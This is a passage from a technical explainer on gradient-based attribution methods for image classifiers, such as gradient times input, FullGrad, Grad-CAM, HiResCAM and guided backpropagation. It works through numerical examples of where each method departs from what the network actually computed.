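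The equality needs every linear piece of the activation function to lie on a line through the origin. Shrikumar and colleagues require only that the activation functions be piecewise linear, which is too broad. A ReLU that levels off at 6 is piecewise linear, but at $z = 8$ its ratio of output to input is 0.75 and its slope is 0.

The equivalence also makes dividing by small numbers much less of a concern. The product form has no division, so Shrikumar and colleagues recommend it to avoid the rule's numerical instability. If a unit's contributions nearly cancel, its activation is small, and so is the relevance it receives from above, unless the score is very sensitive to that unit. Very large messages of opposite sign can still occur, but only where the network multiplies a small difference by a large weight.

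### Where the map stops holding

The local map predicts that setting $x_2$ to zero will raise the output by 4, and it does. It also predicts that setting $x_1$ to zero will lower the output by 6, from 1 to −5, but the output actually rises to 4.

| Inputs set to zero | Output predicted by the local map | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 5 | 5 |
| $x_1$ | −5 | 4 |
| both | −1 | 1 |

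With $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the pre-activation of $h_2$ is 1.5, so the unit switches on and adds 6 to the output. The pre-activation of $h_1$ is −1, so $h_1$ switches off and contributes 0, whereas under the local map it would subtract 3. These two differences account for the gap of 9 between the prediction and the result.

We can see where the prediction goes wrong by lowering $x_1$ gradually. As $x_1$ drops from 2 to 1.5, the output falls with a slope of 3, as predicted, and reaches −0.5. At $x_1 = 1.5$, $h_2$ switches on, and the output then rises slowly to 0 at $x_1 = 1$, where $h_1$ switches off. Below that point, the output rises by 4 for each unit decrease in $x_1$.

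The credit of +6 is still correct for the sum that the network computed at (2, 1). But $x_1$ also kept $h_2$ inactive, and this effect doesn't appear in the credit because an inactive unit has no term in the sum. Removing a region that is bright in a map of gradient times input may therefore raise the score. The usual fix is to compare the input with a reference input.

No other pair of scores would have predicted the effect of every removal either. Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-$n$, which holds if, for every set of $n$ inputs, their scores add up to the drop in output when we set those inputs to zero. In the example, removing $x_1$ alone gives a drop of −3 and removing $x_2$ alone a drop of −4, so the scores would have to be −3 and −4. These add up to −7, but removing both inputs leaves the output unchanged. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five attribution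 methods they compare has the property for all $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input is not enough to describe how inputs interact.

The gradient times input attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the value that the local formula would give at zero. This value can be far from $f(0)$, the network's actual output there. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* derives the method from a first-order Taylor approximation and gives the common description that it approximately decomposes $f(x) - f(0)$. In the last row of the table, that difference is 0, but the attributions add up to 2.

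Crossing from one region into another changes the attributions abruptly, even when the output barely changes. At $x = (1.51, 1)$ the output is −0.47 and the attributions are 4.53 and −4. At $x = (1.49, 1)$ the output is −0.49 and the attributions are −1.49 and 0. Sarpong and Commey summarise attacks that exploit this by changing a photograph almost imperceptibly, which preserves the prediction but substantially alters the heatmap. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) blame the sharp transitions in ReLU networks for the noisy look of plain gradient maps. They warn that smoothing the maps makes them less faithful to the network.

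Ruiz and colleagues argue instead that the noise arises because $J$ mixes evidence for and against the class with information that has no effect on the score. For each photograph, their method learns a number between 0 and 1 for each filter and uses it to divide the filter's weights between a positive and a negative part. Paths that stay in the positive parts of all layers form one linear map, and paths that stay in the negative parts form another. Paths that switch between them form a third map, which the method treats as nuisance and omits from the heatmap. The method learns the numbers by maximizing the first map's output, minimizing the second's, and pushing the third's towards zero. Ruiz and colleagues report that their heatmaps for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are cleaner and agree better with each pixel's true effect. But the omitted paths are part of the network's calculation, and their total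 can be near zero even when individual pixels contribute a lot to it.

### FullGrad and the bias terms

A single layer's bias is the same for every photograph, but in a deep network $c(x)$ varies with the image because the masks determine which biases get through and with what weight. It can carry a good deal of information about the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, mentions a model that correctly classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images using only this term. The dataset has 100 classes, so guessing would get about 1% right.

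Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, assign this term to the individual units. Their argument starts from a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k$, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives $f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x$. To include biases, they treat each one as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which leads to

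$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b.$$

The second term is $c(x)$, now written as a sum with one product per bias. In the example, the biases are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the output's derivatives with respect to them are 3, 0 and −1, so the products are 0, 0 and −1, and $c$ is −1. At $x = (0, 1)$, where $h_2$ is on and $h_1$ is off, the derivatives are 0, 4 and −1, so the products are 0, 2 and −1, and $c$ is 1.

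Srinivas and Fleuret argue that these extra numbers are necessary. A heatmap is complete if we can recover the output from the map and the input. It has weak dependence if it stays the same throughout a region in which the network is linear. The two prove that no heatmap can have both properties for piecewise linear functions in general, because a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, which $D$ scores can't fully describe. Their full representation, made up of the gradient and all the bias products, has both properties.

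They illustrate the benefit with the function $f(x) = a - \text{ReLU}(b - x)$, with $a = b = 1$. At $x = 2$ the ReLU is off and the output is 1, but the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit. The full representation gives 1 to the bias $a$ and 0 to $b$. This accounts for the output, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know which part of the input mattered, since the output reaches 1 only because $x$ is large enough to switch the ReLU off.

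The method also has to account for constants that don't appear as biases in the code. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages collected during training, subtracts such constants, and Srinivas and Fleuret observe that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. For smooth nonlinearities, they take the tangent at the current pre-activation and count its intercept as a bias. For example, a sigmoid unit with a pre-activation of 2 outputs 0.88. The tangent's slope times the pre-activation gives 0.21 of this, and the other 0.67 is the intercept, so most of the output counts as bias.

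In a convolutional layer, the derivative with respect to a channel's shared bias differs from position to position, so each channel has a map of bias products. The map shows where units were on and affected the score, and each value stands for the group of pixels in the unit's receptive field. The FullGrad heatmap adds up these maps for all channels and layers, together with the map of gradient times input:

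$$S_f(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_l \sum_{c} \psi\big(f^b_{l,c}(x)\big).$$

Here $f^b_{l,c}$ is the map of bias products for channel $c$ of layer $l$. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

These steps make the sum inexact. Taking absolute values discards the signs, and rescaling each map separately makes a channel with tiny bias products as bright as one with large products. The heatmap also omits the biases of fully connected layers, because those biases have no spatial position. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the heatmap is approximate and that only the full set of products is exact.

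Their tests concern the heatmap. In one, they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs, and the output of a VGG-16 network changed least with FullGrad's ranking. In another, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-100 images and retrained a classifier, whose accuracy fell most with FullGrad's ranking. The competing methods included plain gradients and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input. Dropping the absolute values improved FullGrad's results in a third test, which involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but worsened them in the first two. The results support FullGrad as a way of finding important regions, but they don't show that its pixel scores measure contributions.

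*LibraGrad* (2024) describes a variant, FullGrad+, that also adds the gradient times activation of every hidden layer. The products at any one layer already add up to the score, apart from the contribution of biases in later layers, so FullGrad+ counts much of the score several times.

### Which score to start from

Each of these calculations starts from a single number at the top of the network. For a class, that number could be its logit, its probability or the difference between two logits, and the choice can change which regions look important.

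Suppose the output $y$ in the example is the logit of class A, and class B has the logit $3x_1 - x_2 - 5$ near $x = (2, 1)$. At $x = (2, 1)$, the logits are 1 and 0, so A has a probability of 0.73.

| Score explained | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 6 | −4 | −1 |
| Logit of B | 6 | −1 | −5 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 0 | −3 | 4 |

In the map for A's logit, $x_1$ is the strongest evidence for A. But it adds just as much to B's logit, so small changes in $x_1$ don't affect the decision between A and B.

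The gradient of the probability takes the other classes into account. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of the softmax, which leads to

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right).$$

The bracket is the gradient of the class's own logit minus the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the corresponding result for heatmaps, that a probability's map is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. With two classes, the formula reduces to $P_A P_B$ times the gradient of the logit difference. In the example this gives $0.197 \times (0, -3)$, or about (0, −0.59), which has the same pattern as the last row of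 the table.

The factor in front makes the gradient very small when the network is confident. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the factor is about 0.001, and at higher probabilities the gradient can vanish altogether. Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and rarely saw any difference. We would expect this for a map made from a single gradient, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $1/P_c$, and rescaling the map for display removes that factor.

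Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more fundamental objection to logits. The softmax output doesn't change if we add the same function of the input to every logit. If we add $-3x_1$ to both logits in the example, A's logit becomes $-4x_2 - 1$. The credit of $x_1$ drops from 6 to 0, but the probabilities stay the same for every input. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly favor either version. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

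To explain why logit gradients usually look sensible, they hypothesize that a classifier's logits also define a model of what images of each class look like, and that ordinary training happens to bring this model close to the real distribution of images. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network. Training the network to improve the match made its gradients more structured and better at explaining its behaviour, while training it to worsen the match had the opposite effect. Improving the match also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

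The local map does account for how a given network computed a given logit, so "meaningless" is too strong. The objection does apply when people read a logit map as explaining the decision. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2016, subtracting the average weight over all classes from each class's weights in the last layer. An input that adds equally to every class then gets no credit. Subtracting the average logit also cancels any common shift, so it meets the later objection too. For the narrower question of why the network chose A and not B, the natural starting point is the difference between their logits.

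Sources disagree on whether to use probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their average gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse. Grad-CAM-family methods tended to do better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits, while results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. The benchmark is the better guide to performance because Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from theory and report only preliminary tests, but it measures performance only by its own definition of a good map.

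A hidden unit has no softmax after it, so the objection about common shifts doesn't apply. We can map either its activation or its pre-activation, and for an active ReLU unit the two maps are the same. When the unit is inactive, its activation and gradient are both zero, so the activation map is blank, but the pre-activation can still be split. At (2, 1) the pre-activation of $h_2$ is −0.5, made up of −2 from $x_1$, +1 from $x_2$ and +0.5 from the bias. This split shows that $x_1$ was keeping the unit off, which can't be seen in the map for $y$.

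## Heatmaps from hidden layers: pooling, class activation maps and upsampling

The backward pass that computes gradient times input also produces the derivative of the score at every layer on the way down. We can therefore stop at a hidden layer and multiply there instead. For a class logit $S$ and the activation $a_{p,c}$ of channel $c$ at position $p$, the contribution is

$$R_{p,c} = a_{p,c}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{p,c}}.$$

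As before, the products add up to the logit apart from bias terms, here only those of the layers above.

### Adding up by position or by channel

All the interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* use this product, including those that trace "labrador retriever" back to floppy ears. We can sum the products by position or by channel, as with a single unit's contributions. An example with two channels and invented numbers shows what each sum leaves out.

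| Position | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog's back | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rug | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Channel total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A heatmap of the position totals would be brightest at the ear, but it wouldn't show that a quarter of the ear's total came from the fur detector. The floppy-ear detector has the largest channel total, while the fur detector's total is zero because the 3 it added on the dog cancels the 3 it subtracted on the rug.

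Channel totals can also understate a feature that the network has spread over several channels. Olah and colleagues found that GoogLeNet has multiple floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, lengths and surroundings. Each may get only a small part of the credit for the ear. To reduce the number of parts, Olah and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations with a few groups of units, each with its own spatial pattern and mix of channels. A group's attribution is the dot product of its activations with the gradient, so the group attributions add up to the same total, apart from the factorisation's error. The groups have to be computed again for each photograph.

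The same product can connect two hidden layers. To see what produced the floppy-ear detection, we replace the logit with the floppy-ear activation $h$ and compute $a_i\,\partial h/\partial a_i$ for each unit $i$ in a lower layer. In one of the interfaces, clicking on a channel shows which lower channels contributed most to it and which higher channels it supported most. Multiplying $a_i\,\partial h/\partial a_i$ by $\partial S/\partial h$ gives the part of unit $i$'s contribution to the logit that passed through the ear detection. If no connection bypasses the ear's layer, then by the chain rule these parts, summed over all units in that layer, equal unit $i$'s whole contribution.

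### Max pooling and strided layers

Pooling layers make these maps noisy. If a max-pooling window has activations (5, 4.9, 0, 0), its output is 5, and the gradient of that output is 1 for the first cell and 0 for the others. Gradient times activation therefore gives the first cell all the credit. This correctly describes the calculation, since the network passed on the 5 and dropped the 4.9. But deleting the first cell only lowers the output to 4.9. And if the second activation rises from 4.9 to 5.1, all the credit moves to the second cell, though the output hardly changes.

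Olah and colleagues instead divide the gradient among the cells in proportion to their activations. The first cell gets 5/9.9, or about 50.5%, and the second gets about 49.5%. Raising the second cell's activation from 4.9 to 5.1 increases its share by only about one percentage point.

This relaxation doesn't conserve the total. Multiplying the two shares by the activations gives 2.525 and 2.425, which add up to 4.95 instead of 5. For a window of (5, 2.5, 2.5, 0), the total would be only 3.75. The result is also no longer the gradient of the actual network. Olah and colleagues adopted the relaxation to keep noise from dominating their demonstrations and don't claim it is more faithful.

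They also had to cancel checkerboard patterns, which arise when a layer moves its window by more than one cell at a time. With a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 2, a cell away from the border falls under one, two or four placements of the filter, depending on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even. Even if every weight is 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, the cells get gradients of 1, 2 and 4 in a repeating pattern. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains that the backward pass through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, which also causes checkerboards when networks use it in the forward pass.

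The pattern can appear even when the placements don't overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2 to a 16 × 16 image of ones. Each cell is multiplied by only one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 in one cell of every 2 × 2 block and 1 in the other three. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points to a more extreme case in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Both contain 1 × 1 convolutions with a stride of 2, which use one cell in four and pass no gradient to the rest.

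Max pooling also adds noise to the gradients. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) examined how rapidly gradients vary from cell to cell and found that fine-grained variation jumped at each max-pooling operation between the blocks of a ResNet. Gradients after average pooling had less of this variation.

The checkerboards are a true property of the gradient, because the network is more sensitive to some cells than to their neighbours. But a strided layer's grid is in the same place for every photograph, so it doesn't help us find what made a unit fire.

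### Class activation maps

Global average pooling causes none of these problems. It replaces each channel's entire grid with its mean, so every position gets the same gradient. Zhou and colleagues used this in class activation mapping (CAM), published in 2016. It applies to networks in which global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and feeds a linear classifier. With $Z$ positions, a weight $w_c$ from channel $c$ to the class, and a bias $b$, the logit is

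$$S = \sum_c w_c \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p a_{p,c}\Big) + b = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p M_p + b, \qquad M_p = \sum_c w_c\, a_{p,c}.$$

The second form only changes the order of the sums. The values $M_p$ make up the class activation map, and their average plus the bias equals the logit exactly.

Suppose there are four positions and two channels. The first channel has a weight of 2 and activations (4, 0, 0, 0), and the second has a weight of −1 and activations (0, 2, 0, 2). The map is (8, −2, 0, −2), and averaging it gives 1. Pooling first gives the same result, because both channels have a mean of 1 and $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$.

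Here CAM matches gradient times activation up to a constant factor. The derivative of $S$ with respect to $a_{p,c}$ is $w_c/Z$ at every position, so summing the products over channels gives $M_p/Z$. Because the derivative is the same at every position, a ReLU channel in this layer can't raise the logit in one place and lower it in another, as the fur channel did in the invented example. Such cancellation can happen only in a lower layer or with a different kind of classifier.

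### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Networks such as VGG-16 have several fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer, so they have no single weight from a channel to a class. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses the channel's average gradient instead:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{p,c}}, \qquad G_p = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c\, a_{p,c}\Big).$$

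In a network with global average pooling, $\alpha_c$ equals $w_c/Z$, and Grad-CAM gives a rescaled class activation map with negative values set to zero. In other networks the gradient can vary between positions, and averaging removes this variation. Three cases with one channel and two positions show what can go wrong.

| Activations | Gradients | Average gradient | Grad-CAM map | Activation × gradient |
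|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| 0, 1 | 3, −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

In the first case, one position raises the logit by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, but the Grad-CAM map is blank. In the second, Grad-CAM highlights the position that lowered the logit. In the third, it gives half the credit to a position with no influence on the logit.

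*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes adding up the products in the last column over channels, the same calculation that gave the position totals for the labrador. The paper proves that for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM reflects the locations the model used, and that Grad-CAM offers no such guarantee. HiResCAM has this guarantee because the logit in such a network is a weighted sum of the last convolutional activations plus a bias. The gradients are the weights, so the HiResCAM values and the bias add up to the logit. If there are more ReLU layers between those activations and the logit, the usual limits of the local linear map apply.

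In one of the paper's examples, the Grad-CAM map suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM shows that other parts of the photograph also contributed. In a crowd-sourced comparison, Grad-CAM often highlighted bigger and rounder regions than HiResCAM did.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether CAM methods highlight parts of an image that can't have affected the network's output. They trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM methods they examined still gave positive scores there, and they measured the effect on two new datasets. They also showed mathematically that Grad-CAM can do this in a simple untrained network. The third case in the table shows one way this can happen. A channel gets its weight from one part of the image, and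 Grad-CAM then applies that weight wherever the channel is active.

Averaging the gradient evens out some of the noise that pooling and strides leave in it, and may be acceptable to someone who only wants an object's rough location. HiResCAM is better for tracing what produced a score because its values are the actual terms of the sum.

### Stretching the map over the photograph

A map from the last convolutional layer often has only 7 × 7 positions. To lay it over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, we stretch each position to 32 × 32 pixels, usually with interpolation that blends neighbouring values. The smooth contours come from the interpolation and add no information about the network.

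In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) made maps from several layers of ResNet-18. The maps from deeper layers looked smoother, which they expected because those maps are stretched from smaller grids. In the last convolutional layer, the highlighted area also spread beyond the object. These maps show how a training image influences a prediction on another image, but they are stretched in the same way.

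Stretching assumes that the activations at a hidden position come from the pixels directly beneath it. This is a reasonable first guess in a convolutional network, where a unit's receptive field is centred on those pixels. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, cite earlier measurements showing that most of the influence on a unit comes from a roughly bell-shaped region much smaller than the full receptive field.

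But a unit high in the network may respond to something near the edge of its large receptive field. For example, a unit centred on a dog's chest may fire because of the head above it. The unit's contribution to the logit may be correct, but stretching the heatmap to image size would place that contribution on the chest rather than the head.

The assumption is much weaker for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each as a vector called a token. Their attention layers let every token draw on every other, even early in the network. Kim and colleagues studied the transformer CLIP ViT-L/14 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on an irrelevant patch of background. Tracing that activation back to the input led to a heap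 of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another feature fired at seemingly arbitrary places, but tracing it back led to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 in a third.

They tested the tracing by adding image patches to a blank canvas in order of importance. At most layers, a feature regained its activation faster when patches were ranked by their traced scores than when they were ranked by the feature's activation at each patch. A map of where a feature is active can therefore fail to show which parts of the image caused the activation.

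### Sharing Ratio Decomposition

Instead of stretching a coarse map, we can continue the calculation down to the pixels. Kim and colleagues use the term instance-specific effective receptive field for the map of pixels that drove a particular activation in a particular image. For convolutional networks they compute it with Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which treats all the channels at a position as one vector. The pre-activation vector $v_j$ at position $j$ is a sum of vectors $\hat v_{i \to j}$, one from each position $i$ in the layer below. The share of position $i$ is

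$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i \to j},\, v_j \rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2},$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The shares add up to 1. A position's pixel map is the sum of the pixel maps of the positions below it, weighted by their shares, and each pixel starts out with a map containing only itself.

Kim and colleagues prefer vectors because scores for individual channels have to be combined, and the way we combine them can change how source positions rank. Suppose one position has channel scores of (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4). The second ranks higher if we add the signed scores, but the first ranks higher if we add their absolute values.

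SRD avoids this choice, but it assigns credit by how much each position contributes to the whole vector, whichever class we ask about. Suppose two positions send the vectors (5, 1) and (−2, 3), which add up to (3, 4). Their shares are 19/25 = 0.76 and 6/25 = 0.24. If the class depends only on the second channel, the second position supplied 3 of the 4 units that mattered but gets only 0.24 of the credit. The class enters only at the top layer, through Grad-CAM scores. Kim and colleagues subtract the average over all classes from these scores and then remove negative values.

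They tested SRD on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Localisation in the table below is the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the outline. To measure fidelity, they set 200 random pixels to zero, recorded the drop in the logit, and correlated it with the sum of those pixels' scores.

| Method and map size | Localisation, VGG-16 | Fidelity, VGG-16 | Localisation, ResNet-50 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 |
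|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 224 × 224 | 0.394 | 0.093 | 0.370 | 0.063 |
| Grad-CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.424 | 0.128 |
| LayerCAM, 28 × 28 | 0.435 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.135 |
| SRD, 28 × 28 | 0.566 | 0.206 | 0.579 | 0.142 |
| SRD, 224 × 224 | 0.561 | 0.069 | 0.576 | 0.082 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that SRD consistently outperformed the other methods, but that result depends on choosing the best map size for each measure. At 28 × 28, SRD has the highest fidelity, narrowly ahead of LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM. At full resolution, its fidelity is well below Grad-CAM's, and on VGG-16 it is even below the plain gradient's. The fidelity measure may favour coarse maps, since none of the full-resolution methods in the comparison beat a coarse one.

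The gain in localisation is larger, but part of it comes from the subtraction and the removal of negative values at the top layer. Without these steps, full-resolution SRD scored 0.490 and 0.507. A map also scores higher on localisation for staying on the object, even if the network relied on the background.

Kim and colleagues also made almost invisible changes to photographs to push each method's map towards that of a different image. SRD's maps changed less than those of the other full-resolution methods they attacked. They set all the class weights to 1 for this test, so the result applies to the tracing through the layers and not to the complete class map.

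### Contribution decomposition of channels

Channel totals don't depend on where the evidence lies in the image, so they are easy to compare across photographs. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use them to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Their method, CODEC, starts by computing how much each hidden unit contributes to the highest logit. They did this in ResNet-50 for 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using integrated gradients with ten steps instead of a single gradient, and summed the contributions over positions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's channel totals. Each feature of the autoencoder, or mode, is one such group of channels.

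Modes trained on contributions reproduced them with an average $R^2$ of 0.85, and modes trained on activations reproduced those with 0.84, so contributions are not much easier to compress. But the contribution modes matched what the network did more closely. In the middle layers, they correlated more strongly with ImageNet classes than activation modes did, although the autoencoder never saw the class labels.

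Melander and colleagues also tested the modes by removing channels. For the class "black widow", they took the two most correlated modes and removed the top 2% of channels. Accuracy on black widows dropped sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little except black widows. In tests across the 1,000 classes, disabling the target class took fewer removals when channels were chosen from contribution modes than from activation modes. These tests are stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because they measure the effect of changing the network.

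Melander and colleagues also found that in early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones as well. The two partly cancel, so a channel's total can hide how large they are. This link weakened with depth, which they describe as unexpected, but the architecture explains some of it. ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier, so in its last block a channel's gradient times activation has the same sign at every position.

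CODEC then sets negative totals to 0 before it looks for modes. A channel that adds 5 in one region and subtracts 4 in another counts as 1. The modes therefore can't reveal a group of channels that together suppress a class.

To locate a mode's evidence in a photograph, Melander and colleagues follow the gradient from the logit through the mode's channels to the pixels, and multiply by the pixel values:

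$$C_i = x_i \sum_{c \in \text{mode}} \sum_p \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{p,c}}\,\frac{\partial a_{p,c}}{\partial x_i}.$$

This map is the part of gradient times input that passes through those channels, so it needs no upsampling. Two modes linked to violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. The pixel values don't add up to the contributions that defined the mode, because those contributions came from integrated gradients, while the maps use a single gradient to save time. For display, Melander and colleagues also keep only positive values, filter out noise and increase the contrast.

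Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to a vision transformer, ViT-B, by treating its tokens as positions. Removing channels chosen using contribution modes again worked better than removing those chosen using activation modes, but removal was less effective than in ResNet-50. They suspect that summing over tokens may not suit how transformers organise their computations.

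## Raw gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues and the deconvolution maps of Zeiler and Fergus have the same resolution as the input image, so they need no upsampling. In 2014, Springenberg and others introduced a third such method, guided backpropagation. All three send a signal back through the same weights and differ only in how they handle ReLUs. Yet gradient maps are noisy, while the other two methods produce crisp outlines that people find easy to read. Much of the later research is about whether those outlines explain anything.

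### Three rules for a ReLU

A gradient map needs one value per pixel, but a colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021), Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three. For example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.5.

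Deconvolution starts from one activation and repeats three steps at each layer on the way back to the image. The unpooling step places each backward signal where the largest activation was in its max-pooling window. The method stores that location, called a switch, during the forward pass. If a window has activations (1, 5, 2, 0), its switch points to the second cell, and a backward signal of 3 becomes (0, 3, 0, 0). The rectification step sets negative signals to zero. The filtering step convolves the result with the layer's filters, flipped horizontally and vertically.

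Ayyar and colleagues show that deconvolution's unpooling and filtering steps are the same as in ordinary backpropagation. The gradient of max pooling also goes to the winning cell, and differentiating a convolution also gives the flipped filter. Only the rectification differs. Backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU if the unit was active in the forward pass, whereas deconvolution passes it if the signal itself is positive.

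Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive, as the gradient requires, and the signal itself is positive, as deconvolution requires. Springenberg and others had built a network out of convolutional layers alone, so it had no pooling switches. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) explains that deconvolution relies on these switches to identify which pixels mattered in a particular photograph, and so would not have worked on that network. Adding the gradient's condition gave the method another source of information about the photograph, and also sharpened the pictures for networks with pooling.

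Let $z_j$ be a unit's pre-activation and $r_j$ the signal that reaches it from above. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three rules are then

$$\text{gradient: } r_j\,\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0], \qquad \text{deconvolution: } r_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j > 0], \qquad \text{guided: } r_j\,\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[r_j > 0].$$

Four units cover all the combinations of signs.

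| Unit | Pre-activation | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active and lowered the score, but only the gradient passes its signal down. Unit 2 was inactive and had no effect on the score, but deconvolution still passes its signal down. The rules give the same result for units 3 and 4.

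### What the two changes give up

The gradient is the linear part of the local linear map, so it depends on which units are active. Deconvolution can depart from this map because its signal can pass through units that were off. In the two-input network $y = 3h_1 + 4h_2 - h_3$, for example, $h_2$ is off at (2, 1). The gradient there is (3, −4) and includes no contribution from $h_2$, but deconvolution can still send a signal through it.

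The hidden units receive signals of 3, 4 and −1. Deconvolution drops the −1 and keeps the other two. The inputs get 3 and −3 from $h_1$, and −4 and 4 from the inactive $h_2$, so the result is (−1, 1). Both signs are wrong, because raising $x_1$ slightly would increase the output and raising $x_2$ slightly would decrease it. Without pooling switches to restrict it, deconvolution can produce signs opposite to the inputs' actual effects on the output.

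Guided backpropagation uses only active units, so it follows only paths in the local map. In the example, it keeps only the signal to $h_1$ and gives (3, −3). Multiplying by the inputs gives 6 and −3, which add up to 3, but the output is 1. The missing −2 is the contribution of $h_3$, an active unit that lowered the score. Guided backpropagation therefore doesn't guarantee that the contributions and bias terms add up to the score.

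Guided backpropagation also loses some evidence in favour of the score. When a lower unit weakens an active unit that opposes the class, the local map gives the lower unit positive credit. Guided backpropagation omits this credit because it sets the negative gradient at the opposing unit to zero.

Both changes make the result nonlinear in the score we start from. With ordinary gradients, the map for the difference between two logits equals the difference between their maps. Suppose an active unit receives a signal of 3 from logit A and 5 from logit B. Guided backpropagation passes on both signals when we compute the maps separately, and they differ by −2. If we start from A minus B, the unit receives −2 and guided backpropagation passes on nothing. Starting from a logit difference works well for gradients, but here it can hide every unit that receives a larger signal from B than from A.

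### Why the maps look like the photograph

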